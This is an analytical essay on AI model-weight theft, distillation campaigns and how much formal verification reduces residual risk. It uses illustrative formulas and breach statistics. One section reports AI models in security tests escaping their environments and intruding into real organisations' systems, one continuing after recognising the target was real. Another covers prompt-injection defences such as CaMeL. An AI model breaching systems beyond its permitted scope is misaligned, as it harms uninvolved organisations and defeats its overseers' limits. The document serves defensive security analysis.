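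The rival doesn't get the weights, so it still needs its own model and the computing power to train it, and it has to start again when a better model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, and can also take a model that the developer has never released.

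Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may copy abilities that those answers barely cover. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. The original developer's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It is unclear how much of those models' ability comes from distillation, because the companies also do their own research.

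Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. But three US agencies also issued a warning in September that named six Chinese companies and listed OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models among the targets as well, according to MeriTalk. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September claims (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. His point about the technique is fair, but it doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts.

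The campaigns are also some of the best evidence of displacement at AI companies, because Anthropic could watch the same group before and after blocking it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. In the formula for residual risk, *d* was close to 1 in both cases. For Anthropic, *r* was probably lower after Zhipu's switch, but the other American company was worse off.

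### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. No outside attacker was involved. The tests involved breaking into simulated computers, and the models went on to break into real ones.

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

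This led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In one incident, an older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while in another the newest model stopped.

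On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases separate from the Hugging Face breach. One came from a misconfiguration at Irregular, which had told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers. Meta's incident reportedly also involved Irregular (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). In OpenAI's second case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't told them how they were allowed to use it.

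| Tests | How the models got outside | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, Hugging Face | They exploited an unknown flaw | Software flaw |
| Anthropic's, at Irregular | The internet connection was open by mistake | Configuration |
| OpenAI's, at Irregular | The internet connection was open by mistake | Configuration |
| UK AI Security Institute | The testers allowed internet access without clear limits | Permissions |

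A proof that the isolation software was correct might have prevented only the Hugging Face breach. The outside systems had ordinary software flaws that proofs could have ruled out, but also weak passwords and services that required no login.

### Proving what an agent is allowed to do

Engineers can't prove that an agent has understood its user, but they can prove what the software around it will permit. For the tests at Irregular, they could have tried to prove that

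no machine in the test network can send data to an address outside it

The attempt would have failed on the real configuration and revealed the open connection. Amazon already offers cloud customers a tool that uses logical analysis to find unintended network paths. The UK institute allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. Testing them on a sealed network would have been less realistic, and the results less useful.

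The same approach works for an agent that reads email. Let *q* be the user's request, and let *e* and *e*′ be any two versions of an outside email. A strict rule would be

actions(*q*, *e*) = actions(*q*, *e*′)

Under a strict rule, the text of an email can't affect what an agent does, so a prompt injection in the email can't either. This property is much like seL4's non-interference. Engineers can prove that the program controlling the agent's tools has it, whatever the model writes. But an agent under this rule couldn't book a meeting at the time an email proposes. A looser rule lets the email's text determine the time but not the action or the recipients.

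In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system of this type. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan and checks each step against a policy. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

The loss is small on these tasks, but it would probably be larger for open-ended work, where an agent has to change its plan because of what it reads. Users also have to write policies and approve exceptions. An attacker can still put false information in fields the policy doesn't restrict, such as the account number on an invoice. A rule about actions also wouldn't stop an agent from leaving a contract deadline out of a summary.

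Even so, narrow permissions can prevent the worst outcomes. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in 2025 that stealing data through an agent requires the agent to have access to private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out, all at once. A developer could prove that no agent that reads bug reports from outsiders can also reach the model weights. Researchers would then have to move some work between agents by hand. Gekker and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes three Irregular employees, ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, well above formal verification, although proofs could be one way to enforce them.

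Distillation is harder to limit this way. Software can enforce a daily quota for each account, but it can't detect when thousands of accounts belong to one company. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A busy customer running coding agents might need that many. A quota of 100 a day would inconvenience such customers, and Alibaba could have got around it with 30,000 accounts. One reseller network was already running more than 20,000 accounts.

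Anthropic therefore relies mostly on detecting patterns and checking the identity of suspicious customers. Claude also gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This makes its answers less useful for training other models, but it also tells honest customers less about how Claude reached them. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access seems to work, but it also prevents the public from using the models.

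## How much risk remains and where it concentrates

Limits on who may use a model, guards at a data centre and the loyalty of its staff would matter just as much if every program were correct. To see how much of the risk does not depend on software correctness, suppose a developer has correct proofs for all the software on its servers, laptops and network equipment, including programs it bought, and experts consider the specifications sensible. This is much more than anyone can do today. The developer's hardware, staff and suppliers' own computers stay as they are.

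### Sorting RAND's 38 routes

RAND lists 38 routes for stealing model weights, and the table sorts them by how much proofs would help. Proofs close the routes that always depend on a software flaw, narrow those that only sometimes do, and leave the rest unchanged. The routes and categories are RAND's, but the sorting is a judgement.

| Category | Routes | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
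| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
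| All | 38 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The six closed routes are the four ways of running unauthorised code, coding mistakes in the access-control system, and existing flaws in machine-learning software. Human intelligence, or working through people, stays completely open. It includes bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the whole organisation, and access the organisation approved.

Some of the routes classed as narrowed could reasonably be classified differently. A verified login program can limit how often someone guesses a password, but it can't protect a weak password once an attacker has a copy of the password file. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Some malicious devices exploit a flaw in the computer, while others pose as a keyboard and type commands. Another person might well put five or six routes in different columns, but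 bribery and armed break-ins would stay where they are.

The result is worse for the 44 routes to algorithmic know-how listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. By the same sorting, formal verification closes 4, narrows 14 and leaves 26 untouched. Most of the extra routes are things like looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing information from a researcher at a conference, or talking to a former employee. They recommend formal verification only at the two highest security levels, first for cryptographic code and then for systems software.

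These counts are better evidence of how much other work is left than of how much risk remains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their list partly by asking whether each route needs its own defences, so 26 untouched routes means roughly 26 separate jobs that proofs don't do. The counts aren't probabilities, because a military takeover of the data centre counts as much as an unpatched server. Most routes are also only one step in a longer attack, so closing one can stop an attack that starts somewhere else.

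They also give five examples of routes that even an amateur could use: exposed credentials, bad configuration, former employees, social engineering and compromised software packages. Proofs would close none of the five and would narrow only bad configuration and compromised packages.

Still, how much risk remains depends on which routes thieves use. Closing 6 of the 38 routes would remove most of the risk if nearly every thief used those six.

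### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers more than 500,000 hours of the security firm's own investigations in 2025. Both reports looked for the first step of each attack.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
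| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Foothold left by another attacker | Not listed | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised website | Not listed | 8% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% |
| Another organisation's systems | Not listed | 5% |
| Everything else | About 34% | 13% |

Both sources attribute a little under a third of breaches to exploited flaws, but the figures match partly by coincidence. Verizon's percentages leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders, and including them lowers the share to about 28%. Mandiant counts only cases where it could identify the way in. The 10% it attributes to footholds left by other attackers probably includes some cases where the earlier attacker got in through a software flaw.

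Suppliers look far more important in Verizon's data than in Mandiant's because the definitions differ. Verizon found some third-party involvement in 48% of breaches. Mandiant's 5% covers only cases where attackers broke into one organisation and used that to enter another.

The samples have other problems. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full version of the same report, says that its contributors change over time and that the team now collects data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. This method easily captures campaigns that use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, so exploited flaws may be overrepresented. The share for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but three points of that fall came from giving live deception its own category. Mandiant's data covers only organisations that hire it, which tend to have had serious attacks.

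Neither sample provides much evidence about state attacks on AI developers. In North America, 98% of the breaches in Verizon's data had a financial motive and only 3% involved espionage (a breach can have both). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) classes 41% of the groups it observed as criminals and 16% as spies. RAND's interviewees said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

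Spies may rely on software flaws more than criminals do. In finance and healthcare, where espionage was a motive in only 2% to 3% of breaches, 20% to 22% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. In education, manufacturing, retail and public administration, espionage was a motive in 15% to 33% of breaches, and 34% to 42% began with an exploited flaw. Bulk collection may have produced some of this pattern, but probably not all of it.

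The remaining risk also depends on the kind of flaw. Of the three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often, two, in business software from SAP and Oracle, were failures to check who was making a request. One let anyone upload files. A proof that the program never crashes, like those Claude wrote for 123 libraries, would not have ruled out either flaw. Ruling them out would have required a specification of who may do what.

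Proofs also help only people who install the verified version. The US government keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of them, and that the median time to fix one was 43 days. An AI developer can probably do better than the average organisation, but it also has old machines.

### An estimate with invented numbers

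Breach statistics count successful attacks, so it helps to write the formula for residual risk in those terms. Let *R* be the number of successful attacks before verification and *R*′ the number afterwards. Then

*R*′/*R* = 1 − *S* × *c* × (1 − *d* × *r*) − (1 − *S*) × *b*

*S* is the share of successful attacks that come through software flaws, and *c* is the fraction of those attacks that proofs block. They replace the single *s* used so far, to separate how attackers get in from how much software the developer has verified. The other letters mean the same as before, except that *r* now compares how often redirected attacks succeed, not how much harm they do, and *b* now counts only attacks that fail because they also needed a software flaw at some point.

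This example uses *S* = 0.4, *c* = 0.7, *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. *S* is set a bit above the published shares to allow for flaws hidden in other categories. The other values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for verified software. With these values, proofs block 28% of attacks, but a quarter of those succeed another way, so the net reduction is 21%. Another 6% of attacks fail because they lack a flaw they needed later. The residual risk is 0.73.

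That 0.73 has three parts:

- 0.54 comes from attacks that never started with a software flaw.
- 0.12 comes from software that nobody has verified.
- 0.07 comes from blocked attackers who switched.

So with these numbers, displacement makes up only about a tenth of what remains. Most of the remaining risk was there all along.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

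| Input | Low value | Residual risk | High value | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, share through software flaws | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| *c*, fraction closed by proofs | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.64 |
| *d*, attackers who switch | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| *r*, their relative success | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| *b*, other attacks that fail | 0 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.61 |

Coverage matters most over these ranges. Even if every blocked attacker switches and does as well as before, the result is 0.94, only 0.21 worse than the starting estimate. Verifying 10% of the relevant software instead of 70% worsens the result by nearly as much.

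At low coverage, the residual risk is probably higher than in the table, because the inputs aren't independent. While other flaws are easy to find, *d* and *r* are close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, so the residual risk is almost 1. Verification may reduce a developer's risk very little until the remaining flaws become scarce, and after that it may reduce it quickly.

The least certain input is *b*. Attacks often combine routes. In Verizon's data, stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of breaches but played some part in 39%. If software flaws are as common in the later steps, *b* could be well above 0.1, and verification would be worth much more than the share of attacks that start with a flaw suggests.

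### The price of the cheapest route

The formula takes *d* as given, but *d* depends on what the other routes cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that the cheapest way to steal a model's weights is through a software flaw and costs $1 million, while deceiving staff would cost $5 million, bribing an engineer $8 million and tampering with hardware $20 million. For comparison, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of a single unknown flaw between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and a theft needs more than one flaw.

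If proofs close the software route, the minimum cost of stealing the weights rises from $1 million to $5 million. Attackers who value the weights at between those amounts give up, including a gang that expects to make $3 million from the theft. A state that values them at $1 billion pays the extra $4 million. Even if only one attempt in four succeeds, the state spends about $20 million per successful theft, or 2% of what the weights are worth to it.

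RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which can spend up to $1,000, $10,000, $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. A well-funded crime syndicate can just afford the theft if it costs $1 million. Raising the cost to $5 million puts it beyond the syndicate's budget, but a leading state can still pay for it as an ordinary operation.

States also pay much less for another attack than a newcomer would because, as RAND points out, an agency builds its tools once and uses them many times. This applies to recruiters and burglars as well as to exploits. Proofs make some of the software flaws an agency has stockpiled worthless, but the agency can still use its recruiters.

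The example also shows that strengthening one defence raises an attacker's minimum cost only until another route becomes the cheapest. Once software is no longer the cheapest route, making it even harder to attack gains nothing against an attacker who is free to choose another. If the developer then spends enough to raise the cost of deception from $5 million to $12 million, the attacker's minimum cost rises only to $8 million, the cost of bribery.

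### Criminals, rivals and states

Different attackers need different inputs. The values below are illustrations again, with *c* at 0.7 throughout.

| Attacker | *S* | *d* | *r* | *b* | Residual risk | Part of it from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Rival companies | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 5% |
| States, routine operations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 13% |
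| States, top-priority operations | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 28% |

Criminals have a low *d* because many can turn to an easier victim. The proofs hardly affect rivals, because buying a model's answers or hiring its engineers is cheaper and less risky than breaking in.

For a top-priority state operation, the result depends mostly on *r*. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed most about the most capable attackers and about the attack routes that would remain, such as recruiting staff or tampering with equipment. The true value of *r* could therefore easily be 0.4 or 0.9 instead of 0.7, which would make the residual risk 0.73 or 0.90, respectively.

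These figures are also ratios, which can hide a large absolute risk. If a top-priority operation had a 60% chance of success before verification, a residual risk of 0.83 leaves it with about a 50% chance, so a proof would do little to reassure a developer who fears such an operation.

### What AI does to the prices

AI has made software flaws easier to find and exploit. Verizon says it has cut the time this takes from months to hours in some cases, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). But slow patching probably contributed more than AI to the rise in exploited flaws up to late 2025, a view that CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes to Verizon's researchers. Mandiant likewise did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

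Attackers mostly used AI for things they already knew how to do. Verizon found that the median attacker had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware used a rare technique. All these figures stop in 2025, and AI has become much better at finding flaws since then. Without proofs, the software route in the cost example might now cost far less than $1 million.

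Deception is getting easier too. Verizon found that the median success rate of simulated attacks was 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for email. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that voice phishing was already the most common way into cloud systems, at 23%. Each call used to need a human caller, but an AI system can make thousands of calls at once in a colleague's voice.

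There are no good cost figures for the other routes, so what follows is reasoning. Attacks through software packages should become much cheaper, because AI agents can do the kind of patient work that the XZ Utils backdoor took. AI can search public records for engineers in debt who might take a bribe, but it doesn't lower the amount they ask for or the risk that they go to the police. AI can help design a device that reads a server's memory, but someone still has to carry it into the building.

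If this is right, proofs and AI together push attackers towards staff and software packages more than towards hardware. Proofs also add less security if AI makes deceiving staff cheaper. For example, if attacking the software costs $1 million and AI cuts the cost of deceiving staff, the next cheapest route, from $5 million to $2 million, closing the software route raises the cost of the cheapest attack by $1 million instead of $4 million.

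### Would a perfect proof have stopped them?

The same assumption, perfect proofs for all the software involved, can be tried on past incidents. This time it includes suppliers' software.

| Would it have stopped the incident? | Incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | OpenAI's models entering Hugging Face; Cathedral entering Anthropic's business systems | Both depended on software flaws |
| Only with a strict rule for packages | XZ Utils, Axios, TanStack, LiteLLM | The malicious code came through an accepted channel |
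| Only if it covered the configuration | Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests at Irregular | Someone had left an internet connection open |
| Only with a narrower policy | Twitter employees passing on user data | Their tools allowed it |
| No | Google, Coinbase, xAI (alleged) | Staff used access they had |
| No | The recorder at OpenAI | It was in a meeting room |
| No | North Korean IT workers | The employer had hired them |
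| No | Snowflake, Marks & Spencer, Clorox (alleged), Arup | Real passwords or deceived staff |
| No | Copying Claude through its answers; the UK institute's test | The system allowed the requests |

That makes 2 clear successes out of 20, 7 that depend on what the specification said, and 11 failures. The 2 in 20 is not a sound estimate of *S*, because many of these cases became well known for not being ordinary hacks, while thousands of breaches in Verizon's data began with a software flaw and got little attention. The seven cases that depend on the specification are more informative. In each, someone could have written a rule that would have helped, but nobody had, and proving that the software followed its existing rules would have changed nothing.

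None of the 20 was a theft of a leading model's weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably two: one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both apparently came from people at outside organisations that the developers had given the weights to. Proofs about Meta's or Mistral's software would not have stopped either leak.

### Which routes come first

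There are so few cases that any ranking of the routes is a judgement. This ranking starts with the most likely route, assuming that proofs cover most of the software between the internet and the weights.

| Target | Criminals | Rival companies | Leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Deceived staff and stolen passwords; unverified software | Buying answers to train an imitation; recruiting staff | Recruiting staff; suppliers; hardware |
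| Know-how | Passwords to office systems | Hiring staff away | Recruiting staff; eavesdropping |
| Customers' data | Outside companies; bribed support workers | Little interest | Staff with access; outside companies |
| How the model behaves | Prompt injection against its users | Little interest | Poisoned packages or training data; insiders who can edit specifications |
| Use of the model | Fraudulent accounts | Fraudulent accounts | Fraudulent accounts |

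States target staff before hardware because one recruited engineer can hand over things that no single server holds, and because intelligence agencies already know how to recruit. RAND's specialists disagreed about how feasible side-channel attacks are but largely agreed that insiders are a serious danger. The case for targeting staff is stronger when the goal is know-how, which the people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently said is best obtained through human intelligence.

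Hardware could rank higher among the remaining risks for a developer that builds data centres abroad. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect from a government that uses its powers against a company operating in its territory.

### What to fund next

Most ways of stealing the weights require getting terabytes of data out, so defences at that step work against a bribed engineer, a stolen password, a poisoned package and a misled AI agent. In the example with a residual risk of 0.73, verifying the rest of the software raises *c* from 0.7 to 1 and lowers the risk to 0.64. If the risk is theft of weights, a limit on outgoing data that stops half of all attempts lowers it from 0.73 to about 0.37.

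A daily limit on outbound data could be very effective, judging by Mandiant's figures. In espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers, the median intruder stayed undetected for 122 days. At one gigabyte a day, that is long enough to copy about 6% of a two-terabyte model. Intrusions with one especially stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average, long enough to copy about 20%. RAND's Level 4 includes such a limit, enforced by hardware.

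The cost example gives the rest of the order: strengthen the cheapest remaining route until another becomes cheaper. For a developer that has already verified its most exposed software, that suggests:

1. Limit outgoing data and remove permission to copy the weights, because this helps against nearly every kind of thief.
2. Require phishing-resistant logins and in-person replacement of lost keys. Deception is probably the next cheapest route, and this costs little.
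3. Delay new packages, check where they came from, and restrict what AI agents can reach. AI is making both routes cheaper to attack.
4. Divide up know-how, but only for the most valuable methods, because this slows research.
5. Protect the hardware with sealed machines, and accept attestations only from known chips. This comes earlier for a developer that expects a top-priority operation by a state.

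Further proofs are most useful where they support this list. Engineers could prove, for example, that the weights can leave only through the program that enforces the limit. A proof about a program far from anything valuable is less urgent.

Gekker and colleagues asked specialists where the whole field should invest. The specialists ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth in importance, one place above formal verification. Sharing information would help particularly against deception and poisoned packages, because attackers reuse the same tricks on many companies.

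Their first choice, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, makes sense given the cost example. A developer can't make theft expensive enough to deter a state that values the weights at $1 billion. Another government might deter it by threatening sanctions or retaliation that would cost the state more than the weights are worth.
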